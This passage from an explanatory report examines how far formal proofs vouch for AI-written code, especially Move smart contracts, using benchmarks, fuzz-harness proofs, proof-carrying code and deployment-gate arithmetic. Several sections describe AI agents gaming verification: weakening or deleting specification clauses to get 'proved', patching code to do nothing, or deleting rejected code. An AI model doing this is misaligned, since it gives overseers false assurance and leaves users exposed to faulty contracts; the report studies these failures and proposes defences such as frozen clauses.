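n ≥ 1, and at least one Eᵢ names a predicate or function
from the specification file
```

The check only reads the text of the program, so it takes less than 10 milliseconds per component and doesn't need a solver. It also can't tell whether a clause is any good. Suppose the specification file for `Max` defines a predicate called `MaxCorrect`:

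| Postcondition of `Max` | Result of the check | What a proof would establish |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Nothing about the result |
| `r >= 0` | Fail | The result is not negative |
| `MaxCorrect(nums, r)`, where `MaxCorrect` means only `r >= 0` | Pass | The result is not negative |
| "`r` is in `nums`, and nothing in `nums` is larger", written out in full | Fail | The result is the maximum |

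A method that always returns 0 would satisfy the second and third postconditions, but only the third passes the check. The fourth states exactly what the user wants but fails because it doesn't use a name from the specification file. Vempaty and colleagues therefore caution that a proof can fail the check without being empty. The share of HumanEval programs with meaningful proofs may differ from the 1.9% that pass. It could be as high as 5.3%, the share with any `ensures` clause.

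The check would give odd results for the Move examples in earlier sections. The clause `ensures result == x / y` would fail, although it describes division exactly. The specification of `transfer` allows the version that creates coins for `0xBAD`, but it would pass because its clauses use the helper function `bal`. Searching for functions with no `ensures` clause would be simpler and still find the most common problem in the Dafny experiment.

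### Verified programs that failed hidden tests

The second experiment used VCG, a system that Vempaty and colleagues built. It divides the work among seven agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7. Separate agents split the problem into components, write the specifications, write the code and work on the proofs. Each component must pass Dafny, the ensures-binding check and any examples in the problem description. Dafny's compiler then translates the program into Rust.

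Vempaty and colleagues called a program fully verified only if every one of its components had passed. They then ran these programs on hidden tests, which the system had not seen:

| Exercises | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| LeetCode problems from VeriContest | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

A specification that is too weak could explain a failure, but there are other possible causes:

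- Dafny's compiler may have turned a correct program into faulty Rust.
- The code that passes test data to the program may have changed it.
- The system may have combined correct components in the wrong way.
- The expected answer in the test may be wrong.
- The program may have run out of time or memory.

The experiment doesn't show how many failures each cause produced, so the two percentages measure how often the whole process produced a program that failed. The percentage that failed because of weak specifications could be much smaller. Some programs that passed may also be wrong on inputs the tests left out.

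A faulty compiler is less of a concern for Move, because the Move Prover checks the bytecode itself.

### Running a postcondition on right and wrong answers

Failed tests show that a program is wrong, but not whether its specification is wrong too. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tests the specification directly. Its benchmark has 1,006 problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Each comes with an English description, a reference specification, a correct Rust program and a proof for Verus, a verifier for Rust.

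Their tool, Post2Exe, turns a postcondition into a small program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. The tool then runs this program on two kinds of cases:

1. For a valid input with the right output, the postcondition should be true. Otherwise, it would reject correct code.
2. For a valid input with a wrong output, the postcondition should be false. Otherwise, it is incomplete.

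The correct outputs come from the reference program, which the programming site has accepted. Xie and colleagues get plausible wrong outputs by running faulty versions of that program, some written by a language model and others by a mutation tool. They also alter some correct outputs directly. Each problem has about 2,250 wrong outputs on average.

One LeetCode problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or [-1, -1] if the number isn't there. The original postcondition accepted [-9, -8], which can't be positions in any list, because it didn't require each value to be -1 or non-negative. Adding that requirement fixed the problem. Post2Exe found 60 incomplete postconditions in the benchmark, even though people had already reviewed the specifications for completeness.

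Unlike mutation testing with the Move Prover, Post2Exe doesn't need a new proof attempt for every mutant, because it only evaluates a condition on particular values. However, it could convert only 85% of the benchmark's postconditions. A computer can't run a statement about every integer, for example, so people had to review such cases by hand.

A similar tool for contracts would need test cases that record all relevant storage, including accounts outside the transaction. It would also need a reliable source of correct answers. Programming sites have judges that can confirm a solution, but a new contract usually has nothing comparable. Even some programming exercises are hard to judge automatically. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), 61 extended problems in the benchmark's repository have no test suites because each would need its own program to judge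 the answers.

Vempaty and colleagues applied Post2Exe to the 1,316 fully verified VeriContest programs that had passed the hidden tests. They also checked whether each precondition was equivalent to the reference one, because a precondition that excludes valid inputs makes a proof easier. Only 535 programs (40.7%) passed every check. Since the other 781 had also been verified and had passed the hidden tests, the problem in most cases was probably the specification. Such a program may be correct, but its proof establishes too little to show that.

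Unlike the Move studies, VeriContest also measures how well models write specifications from an English request without seeing any code. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.16%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 95.43% and 27.24%. Each model had one attempt per task, and the results date from May 2026, so newer models may do better.

The 95.43% can be roughly compared with VCG's results. About 5% of the programs Claude Opus 4.7 wrote directly in Rust failed, compared with about 15% of the fully verified programs it produced inside VCG. Only the first figure includes Codeforces problems, and the two teams ran their tests differently. Even so, the results give no evidence that a proof against a model-written specification made the programs more reliable than those written directly. Some of the failures may have come from VCG's extra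 steps, such as the translation into Rust.

Verifiers also rejected many correct programs. In one task, Xie and colleagues gave the models a correct program and a correct specification, and asked only for the loop invariants and other hints that Verus needs to complete the proof. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 13.82% of the problems at the first attempt. With Verus's error messages and ten rounds of repair, it succeeded on 48.5% of a sample of 200 problems.

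### Why the code and the specification go wrong together

A proof can expose a misunderstanding that affects only the code or only the specification, but not one that affects both in the same way.

Suppose a request has one tempting wrong reading, like the daily limit in the first section that a model misread as a limit on each transfer. There is a 10% chance that the code follows the wrong reading and a 10% chance that the specification does. Assume also that the prover returns "proved" exactly when the two agree. If b is the chance that both are wrong, then

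```
chance of "proved"           =  1 − 2 · (10% − b)
share of proved code wrong   =  b / (chance of "proved")
```

The result depends on how often the two errors occur together:

| How the errors are related | Both wrong (b) | Proved | Share of proved code that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 82% | 1.2% |
| Partly shared | 5% | 90% | 5.6% |
| Always the same | 10% | 100% | 10% |

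In the last row, the proof removes none of the errors. The acceptance rate is also highest there, so a system that nearly always gets "proved" may be repeating its own mistakes. The percentages are invented, and no study has measured b for Move.

If one model writes both the code and the specification, they will probably share some errors. The model may base both on the same misinterpretation of the request. If it lacks knowledge of a type of attack, it will probably leave the defence out of the code and the requirement out of the specification. If it writes the specification after the code, it can copy what the code does, including any mistakes.

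VCG gives the two jobs to separate agents, but this removes only some of these causes, because the agents still run the same model and start from the same problem description.

Asking another model to review the specification helps only if the reviewer catches what the writer missed. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of model-written Verus specifications, some of which accepted wrong outputs or left out assumptions about the input. Language models used as judges missed a quarter of the failures. Tolmach and Klaus also point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement being proved instead of finding the bug.

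Evidence from outside the model is more useful because it can expose a mistake that the code and the specification share. If the request for a daily limit included a worked example in which an account that has already sent 1,000 coins today must not send another, the misread specification would fail on it. The example has to come from a person or an existing document, because one made up by the model may contain the same mistake.

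### Proofs of a property that no model wrote

Another way to avoid shared errors is to prove a property that doesn't depend on the model's interpretation of a request. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of this kind for compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

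The project started from fuzz testing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes. Developers of these libraries had already written small test programs, called fuzz harnesses, for OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. Each harness has an entry point that receives bytes and passes them to the library. The project covered 239 entry points.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the process works:

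1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and other undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. Software generates the statement to prove, which is that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
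4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

The last step makes cheating possible, because a program that does nothing never crashes. So the project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and kept a log of every patch for people to audit.

The work took a few weeks and uncovered hundreds of bugs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, and fuzzing would be unlikely to reach them. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but nobody has to read it.

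Claude wrote the proofs and the patches but did not choose the property to be proved. The developers supplied the harnesses, and the rest of the statement was the same for every library. If Claude misunderstood what a library was for, a proof could fail, but the misunderstanding could not weaken the statement.

The guarantee applies only to these entry points and to inputs under 64 MB, and EconoTimes notes that it doesn't establish that the libraries have no other bugs. It assumes a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and accurate models of RISC-V and Linux. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's observation that most people run these libraries on other kinds of processors, with a different standard library.

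Lim and colleagues argue that the choice of entry points is a more serious limit. They give an example of a library that reads a file in pieces. The `size` is the length of the file, and `pos` is how far the reader has got:

```
read(file, buffer, len):
  if file.pos >= file.size: return 0
  if len > file.size: len = file.size    // should be size - pos
  copy len bytes, starting at file.pos, into buffer
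  file.pos = file.pos + len
  return len
```

If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte file and then tries to read 40 more, only 24 remain. The function copies 40 anyway and runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness doesn't trigger this bug because it reads only once before closing the file. `pos` is 0 for that read, so the limit is correct and the verifier proves that the harness never crashes, despite the bug.

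To close this gap, Lim and colleagues build harnesses that turn the input into any sequence of calls the library's rules allow. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge to other researchers, because proofs about sequences of any length are harder than those about one fixed sequence.

The Move Prover already covers this particular gap. If a contract stored `pos`, the prover would also consider a read that starts at 40.

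Proofs about larger systems have similar limits. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof, written by AI agents, about xv6, a small operating system kernel. The work exposed 11 bugs in the kernel, but the paper states that it proves one precise theorem, not that xv6 is free of bugs. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) recommends always naming the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified". When proofs took years of expert work, readers could usually assume that the property was worth proving, but Keles argues that they no longer can now that AI can produce so many proofs.

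A proof that a contract never crashes would be much less useful in Move, because the language already prevents most memory errors and a contract that never aborted couldn't refuse an invalid request. The closest equivalents are general rules that people write once and apply to many contracts, such as the rule that only minting and burning may change a coin's supply. A model could then write the code and the proof without choosing the rule. But neither a supply rule nor a no-crash proof would have caught a mistake like Moonwell's wrong price.

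## What happens when deployment depends on the verdict?

The best-documented requirements to pass the Move Prover apply to changes in a blockchain's own code. Diem's developers had to verify each change to the framework before merging it, and the prover ran automatically alongside the ordinary tests. Dill and colleagues stress that such a check must be reliable as well as fast, because a test that passes on one run and times out on the next is unacceptable.

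Aptos runs the prover in continuous integration, the automatic checks that start when a developer proposes a change. Park and colleagues expect most harmful changes to fail there before an auditor looks at them. They report that Aptos now needs fewer repeat audits, but don't say how many fewer.

At both companies, people who knew the framework wrote its specifications, and the prover was one check among several. A deployment gate would also have to handle contracts from strangers, some of whom want to steal.

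### Does any blockchain require a proof?

No blockchain appears to require developers to prove that a contract meets its specification before they deploy it. Anyone can publish bytecode on Aptos if it passes the bytecode verifier, which does not check specifications. Gao and colleagues call the Move Prover "inherently offline" because developers run it before deployment. Blackshear, who created Move, encourages Sui developers to try the Sui Prover but mentions no requirement.

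Researchers have proposed stricter rules. *Raziel* (2018) suggested attaching proofs to contracts so that others could check them before running the code. It predicted that not every contract would need one, but that public blockchains would be less willing to accept unverified contracts than blockchains with restricted membership. Bjørner, Chen and colleagues went further in *An Ethereum-compatible blockchain that explicates and ensures design-level safety properties* (2023), a working draft in which they invite collaborators. In their design, every transaction carries a theorem stating that it respects the safety properties of the contracts it calls, and the blockchain checks the proof before executing the transaction.

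Without such a rule, a gate covers only the developers who adopt it. An exchange could keep its deployment key locked until the prover returns "proved", but a thief could still publish an unverified contract elsewhere.

### Proof-carrying code

*Raziel* builds on an older idea called proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program attaches a proof and the receiver checks it. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, designed it for operating systems that run code from untrusted sources inside the kernel, the core of the system. It works like this:

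1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which defines what a program may do.
2. The supplier writes a program and a proof that it follows the policy.
3. The receiver works out from the program exactly which statement needs a proof, and checks that the supplier's proof establishes it.
4. If the proof is valid, the program runs.

In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user's program. An entry consists of a tag and a piece of data, each eight bytes long. The kernel gives the program the address of its own entry, r, and the policy is:

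```
r can be read
r + 8 can be read
if the tag at r is not 0, then r + 8 can be written
```

A program that writes to r + 8 needs a proof that it does so only when the tag isn't zero. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, the check fails unless the altered program is still safe. The receiver doesn't have to trust the supplier or know who it is.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed without further safety checks. Finding proofs was harder. Necula and Lee automated it for their filters but warned that no tool could do so for every program.

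This method's main protection is that the receiver chooses the property. A Move gate that let developers submit their own specifications would lack that protection, because a thief could submit a contract with a specification that permits the theft. To prevent this, the receiver would have to supply at least some of the clauses, such as a rule about who may withdraw money.

The Move Prover also returns a verdict instead of a proof that someone else can check. To enforce the gate on a blockchain, validators would have to run the prover themselves or trust whoever ran it. Validators have to agree on every result, but if they ran the prover themselves, a slow computer might time out on a contract that a fast one could verify.

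### A working gate in Linux

Linux's eBPF system lets users run small programs inside the kernel, but only if a verifier can first show that they are safe. The requirements are the same for every program: it must not access memory it shouldn't, and it must finish.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program first writes up to 800 bytes to an 800-byte buffer and records the number written, n. It then writes at most 800 − n bytes, starting at position n. The second write can't go past byte 800, because n + (800 − n) = 800. But the verifier tracks n and 800 − n separately, each only as a value between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600.

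Two recent systems use a form of proof-carrying code to admit such programs. When the verifier can't show that an operation is safe, it produces a formula that is true if the program reaches the operation and the operation is unsafe. An SMT solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that the formula can never be true. The kernel checks the proof, and the supplier can't choose the formula. In the buffer example, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. According to Cai and colleagues, such proofs can let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to refuse.

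The proof checker can have faults too. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the existing checker. For some kinds of proof step, it accepted any conclusion the supplier gave without checking it. They showed that an attacker could use a forged proof to get an unsafe program past a safety check.

Their replacement, Keel, has a proof in Lean that it accepts only valid proofs. It also has time and memory limits proportional to the size of the input, so an attacker can't stall the kernel with a specially constructed proof. Keel is 1.3 times as fast overall as the checker it replaces. A blockchain that checked proofs would need similar limits, because anyone could submit a proof.

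In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 cases in which Linux's gate, the eBPF verifier, refused a program. In 191 cases (81%), the developer had made a mistake in the program. The other 44 programs were correct as written. Changes to the compiler or its settings fixed 18 of these, changes to the computer's setup fixed 14, and the remaining 12 were refused because of the verifier's limits. The cases came from online questions, bug reports, past fixes and the kernel's own tests, so these figures don't show how often the verifier refuses correct programs in general use.

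### What share of admitted contracts would be bad?

The value of a gate depends on what developers submit as well as on how well the prover works. Call a contract good if it meets the intention and bad if it doesn't. Let p be the share of submitted contracts that are good, a the chance that a good contract passes, and b the chance that a bad one passes. Then

```
good and admitted  =  p · a
bad and admitted   =  (1 − p) · b

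share of admitted
contracts that are bad  =  (1 − p) · b / (p · a + (1 − p) · b)
```

Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.15. The table shows what happens to 10,000 contracts when 70% of them are good and when only 5% are. These numbers are illustrative, because no study has measured p, a or b for AI-written Move contracts.

| | p = 0.7 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Good and admitted | 6,300 | 450 |
| Bad and admitted | 450 | 1,425 |
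| Good and refused | 700 | 50 |
| Bad and refused | 2,550 | 8,075 |
| Share of admitted contracts that are bad | 6.7% | 76% |
| Share of refused contracts that are good | 22% | 0.6% |

The prover works equally well in both columns, but the second has so many bad contracts that the 15% of them that pass outnumber the good ones. A gate at a company with careful developers could resemble the first column, while a gate open to anonymous strangers could resemble the second. A trusted "proved" label might also lower p by giving thieves more reason to submit contracts.

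The ratio of bad to good contracts shows the gate's contribution more directly:

```
bad : good after the gate  =  (bad : good before)  ×  b / a
```

Here b / a is 1/6, so the gate cuts the ratio of bad contracts to good ones to a sixth of what it was. If a model derives the specification from the code, good and bad contracts pass about equally often, so b / a is close to 1 and the gate barely changes that ratio. A thief who writes both the code and the specification can push b close to 1.

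Reducing b helps much more than raising a. With p at 0.7, admitting every good contract would lower the bad share only from 6.7% to 6.0%, while halving b would lower it to 3.4%. Lowering it to 1% would require a b of about 2%. With p at 0.05, the same 1% target would require a b of about 0.05%, which means admitting only one of every 2,000 bad contracts.

Whether 6.7% is acceptable depends on the stakes. In the first column, the gate admits 14 good contracts for every bad one. Deploying all of them pays off only if the average bad contract loses less than 14 times what the average good one gains. That could be true of contracts that hold small sums, but an exchange that holds its users' deposits could lose far more.

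The failure rates that Vempaty and colleagues measured for verified programs can't be used as b, because they are shares of accepted programs and so correspond to the formula's result.

### Trying again until the prover accepts

A language model can submit another version whenever the prover rejects its code. If every new version is a fresh attempt with the same p, a and b, the share of admitted contracts that are bad stays at 6.7%. But every request now ends with an admitted contract, so 10,000 requests produce about 667 bad contracts instead of 450.

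Fresh attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misunderstands a request will probably misunderstand it again. Suppose it always writes good code for 70% of requests and always writes bad code for the other 30%. If each bad version has a separate 15% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is

```
1 − 0.85^10  ≈  80%
```

Almost all the good requests also succeed within ten attempts, so the share of admitted contracts that are bad rises to about 26%. A gate should therefore record how many attempts a contract needed. An attacker can run the prover privately and submit only the version that passes, so limiting submissions wouldn't solve the problem.

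Most coding agents read the prover's message and change something rather than starting over. The effect depends on what they change. One example is the clause `aborts_if amount > staked(user)`, which might have stopped the Thala attack.

If the code doesn't check that a withdrawal is within the user's stake, the prover might report that a user with 100 staked tokens can withdraw 500. An agent can add the check to the code or delete the specification clause that the code violates. Either edit could turn the verdict into "proved", but if the agent deletes the clause, the user can still withdraw 500 tokens.

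In the first column of the table, the gate refused 2,550 bad contracts. Suppose an agent gets 2,000 of them through on a second attempt:

| What the agent did | Good and admitted | Bad and admitted | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the code | 8,300 | 450 | 5.1% |
| Weakened the specification | 6,300 | 2,450 | 28% |

The gate admits 8,750 contracts in both cases, so its acceptance rate doesn't reveal which of the two happened.

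An agent can also help the solver by adding a loop invariant or a lemma. The prover checks these edits too, so unlike an `axiom` or an `assume`, they don't weaken the claim.

A gate can enforce this distinction by freezing the clauses that people have approved. When Grieskamp and colleagues compared coding agents, they froze the bytecode and let the agent write the specification. A gate for AI-written code could do the reverse, letting the agent edit the code, lemmas and loop invariants but sending any change to an approved clause to a person. It would also have to reject new annotations that switch off checks.

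### What feedback does to a model's second attempt

In Grieskamp and colleagues' experiment, 37% to 71% of runs passed the acceptance check on the first try, depending on the model and the method. The rest passed after further attempts, but some of the accepted specifications were incomplete. Grieskamp and colleagues warn that a vaguer specification passes the check more easily.

They never sent a specification back to be strengthened after testing it on the hidden mutants. A deployment gate could likewise hide some worked examples from the model and run them on the finished contract. If the model saw which examples failed and tried again, it could fit the code to those examples, and passing them would be weaker evidence that the contract is correct.

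The prover's feedback is harder to exploit in this way, provided the specification is frozen. A model can pass an ordinary test by making the code return the expected answer for that one input. If it fixed only the input in the prover's counterexample, the next run would probably produce another counterexample, because the specification has to hold for every input.

Clear feedback also leads to more repairs. Zheng and colleagues gave language models 75 eBPF programs that the kernel had refused. Some prompts contained the verifier's raw log. Others contained a clearer message that identified the safety fact the verifier needed and, where possible, the point where the program lost it. These are the numbers of programs each model repaired:

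| Model | Raw log | Clearer message | Raw log, one retry | Clearer message, one retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 | 38 | 30 | 44 |
| GLM 5.2 | 28 | 38 | 47 | 52 |

A repair counted only if the program passed the Linux kernel's verifier and did what it was supposed to do. Without the second condition, a model could have passed by deleting the code that caused the rejection. The verifier can't catch that, because a program that does nothing is safe. A Move specification can catch it if its `ensures` clauses require the payment the function is supposed to make.

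### What to do with each kind of refusal

A gate can respond differently to a confirmed violation, a timeout and an unsupported feature. A sensible order is to try the cheap automatic responses first:

| Reason for "not proved" | Response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed violation of an approved clause | Refuse until someone repairs the code | Delay |
| The approved clause seems wrong | Ask the person who approved it | Expert time, and the risk of a weaker claim |
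| Timeout or "unknown" | Allow more solver time, then ask for a lemma | Computing and model fees |
| Unsupported feature | Ask for a rewrite | Extra work and possible new faults |
| Still unresolved | Human review, or deployment with limits | Expert time, or some remaining risk |

Refusing to deploy a new contract deprives its users of whatever they would have gained from it. Refusing an upgrade can be worse, because the old version keeps running. If an attacker is already exploiting a fault and the proof of the repair times out, the repair can't be deployed. Developers could prepare for this with a verified function that pauses the contract. Whoever controls that function could also freeze users' money, so it needs its own specification.

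A deployment gate could give the solver more time. Ten attempts with different random seeds and a limit of 400 seconds each would take at most about 67 minutes, if the solver respects the limit. Some proofs won't finish however long the solver runs, and a gate open to anyone would need to charge for solver time so that attackers couldn't flood it with hard problems.

Asking for a lemma makes the supplier responsible for finding it, much as proof-carrying code makes the supplier provide the proof. The agent that worked on `pow` needed four turns to produce a specification and lemmas that passed. A model may also never find the right lemma, as happened in most of the cheaper model's attempts at `partition`. Small developers who can't afford a strong model or an expert would then have correct contracts refused more often.

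Zellic's *Tortuga Liquid Staking*, an older audit, reports that the Move Prover could not handle recursive functions, which call themselves. The auditors suggested rewriting the contract's power functions as loops so that developers could add more specifications. Such a rewrite lets the proof go ahead, but the new version may cost more to run or contain a new fault.

Expert human review can take a long time. Trail of Bits spent six months having AI agents build tools for a single review of the Miden virtual machine (Dahlgren, 2026, *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*). The tools helped the team find a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds, and the work produced 95 machine-checked proofs. Miden uses its own assembly language and had almost no developer tools, so a typical Move contract should need much less preparation.

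Reviewing refused contracts can also raise the share of deployed contracts that are bad. Suppose reviewers look at all 3,250 refusals in the first column and approve 95% of the good contracts and 10% of the bad ones. This adds 665 good contracts and 255 bad ones, and the bad share of deployed contracts rises from 6.7% to 9.2%. The extra good contracts may be worth it, but reviewers need to be strict because most of the contracts they see are bad.

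**Runtime checks.** Necula and Lee noted that a supplier could add checks to a program to make its proof easier, at the cost of some speed. In Move, a developer who couldn't prove that a pricing formula was safe could check each result as the contract runs. In outline:

```
out = price(x, y, a)
assert out <= y
assert (x + a) * (y - out) >= x * y
```

If the formula gives a bad price, the trade aborts. The prover no longer has to analyse the formula to show that the product of the reserves never falls, because every completed trade has passed the check. Each trade costs slightly more, and the specification has to list the new reasons to abort. But if the same kind of check always failed in a function that returns deposits, users' money would be stuck.

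**Value limits.** A contract could accept no more than a fixed total amount until it passes a later review. This limits the loss from each contract, but losses can add up. If the 2,550 bad contracts among the refusals each held $10,000, attackers could still take $25.5 million. A limit makes more sense when a contract's only problem is a timeout and someone has looked at the code. The limit also has to cover everything the contract controls, because a contract that can mint coins can do damage while holding almost no money.

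### The case for a gate

A gate that requires a "proved" verdict fails closed, meaning that it refuses the contract if the solver crashes, runs out of time or can't decide. With an audit or a set of tests, by contrast, the contract goes ahead if nobody finds a problem. But if the specification leaves out a requirement, the gate can still let through a contract that violates it.

Developers can also repeat a proof with little effort after every change, which is why Park and colleagues credit the prover with savings on audits. This matters more when a model can rewrite a contract many times a day, faster than any person could review it.

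Others expect AI to make proofs far more common. Willison (2025) links to Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream, because model-written code needs stronger checks and models make verification languages easier to use. Anthropic adds that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough.

Aptos Labs has made the boldest claims about Move. In a May 2026 post on X, quoted in Batycka's *Aptos claims ‘first L1’ status for AI‑assisted formal verification of dynamic dispatch*, the company wrote, "AI writes the specifications, mathematics proves their correctness". The post called the Move Prover an oracle and described the arrangement as a trust layer between the market and the machine.

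The prover shows only that the code meets the AI's specifications, but a reader could easily take Batycka's summary to mean that it shows the specifications are right. The summary also calls the prover "on-chain", but Gao and colleagues say it runs before deployment.

The claims in the company's research papers are more careful than those in the post. Grieskamp and colleagues write that a derived specification can pass verification and still be incomplete. In their paper on dynamic dispatch, they expect harder proofs to need extra help.

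Dynamic dispatch also makes a gate harder to apply. Suppose the market maker let any outside module supply a pricing function. Its proof would need a `requires` clause stating that the function is safe, but the blockchain doesn't enforce `requires` clauses. The market maker could therefore pass the gate and later receive a dangerous function from a thief's unverified module. To prevent this, the developer would have to make the market maker accept only functions from verified modules or check each price at runtime.

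### The case against a gate

Security auditors worry that a gate would make people too confident. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) warns of a "false sense of confidence" when people present formal verification as high assurance. The company mainly worries that a proof about a simplified model may not apply to the software people run. It also considers a complete proof rarely feasible in an audit that lasts a few weeks.

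That objection is weaker for Move than for most of the systems Least Authority audits, because the Move Prover works on the contract's own bytecode. But the company notes that clients don't always have a fully documented specification or precise security goals, and a contract requested in a few English sentences has the same problem. Least Authority still uses formal methods, mainly to find faults and to show human auditors which parts a proof doesn't cover.

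A "proved" label could mislead users even if every developer understood its limits. Most users will never read the specification, and a contract with one weak clause would get the same label as a contract with fifty strong ones. Chen describes a worse case, in which the prover accepted deliberately broken code because a specification in the framework was faulty. A gate could reduce the confusion by publishing the approved clauses in plain language, along with any checks the developers switched off.

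A gate also gives a developer with a deadline a reason to leave difficult clauses out of the specification, because every extra clause can fail. An agent rewarded when the proof succeeds has the same incentive. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as valid, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original.

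The Diem team switched off properties that timed out, even though its gate protected the team's own code. At a deployment gate, the person who writes the specification may also benefit from making it shorter. Having someone else write the specification removes that conflict, but then an expert has to spend time on every new contract, even when a model wrote the code in minutes.
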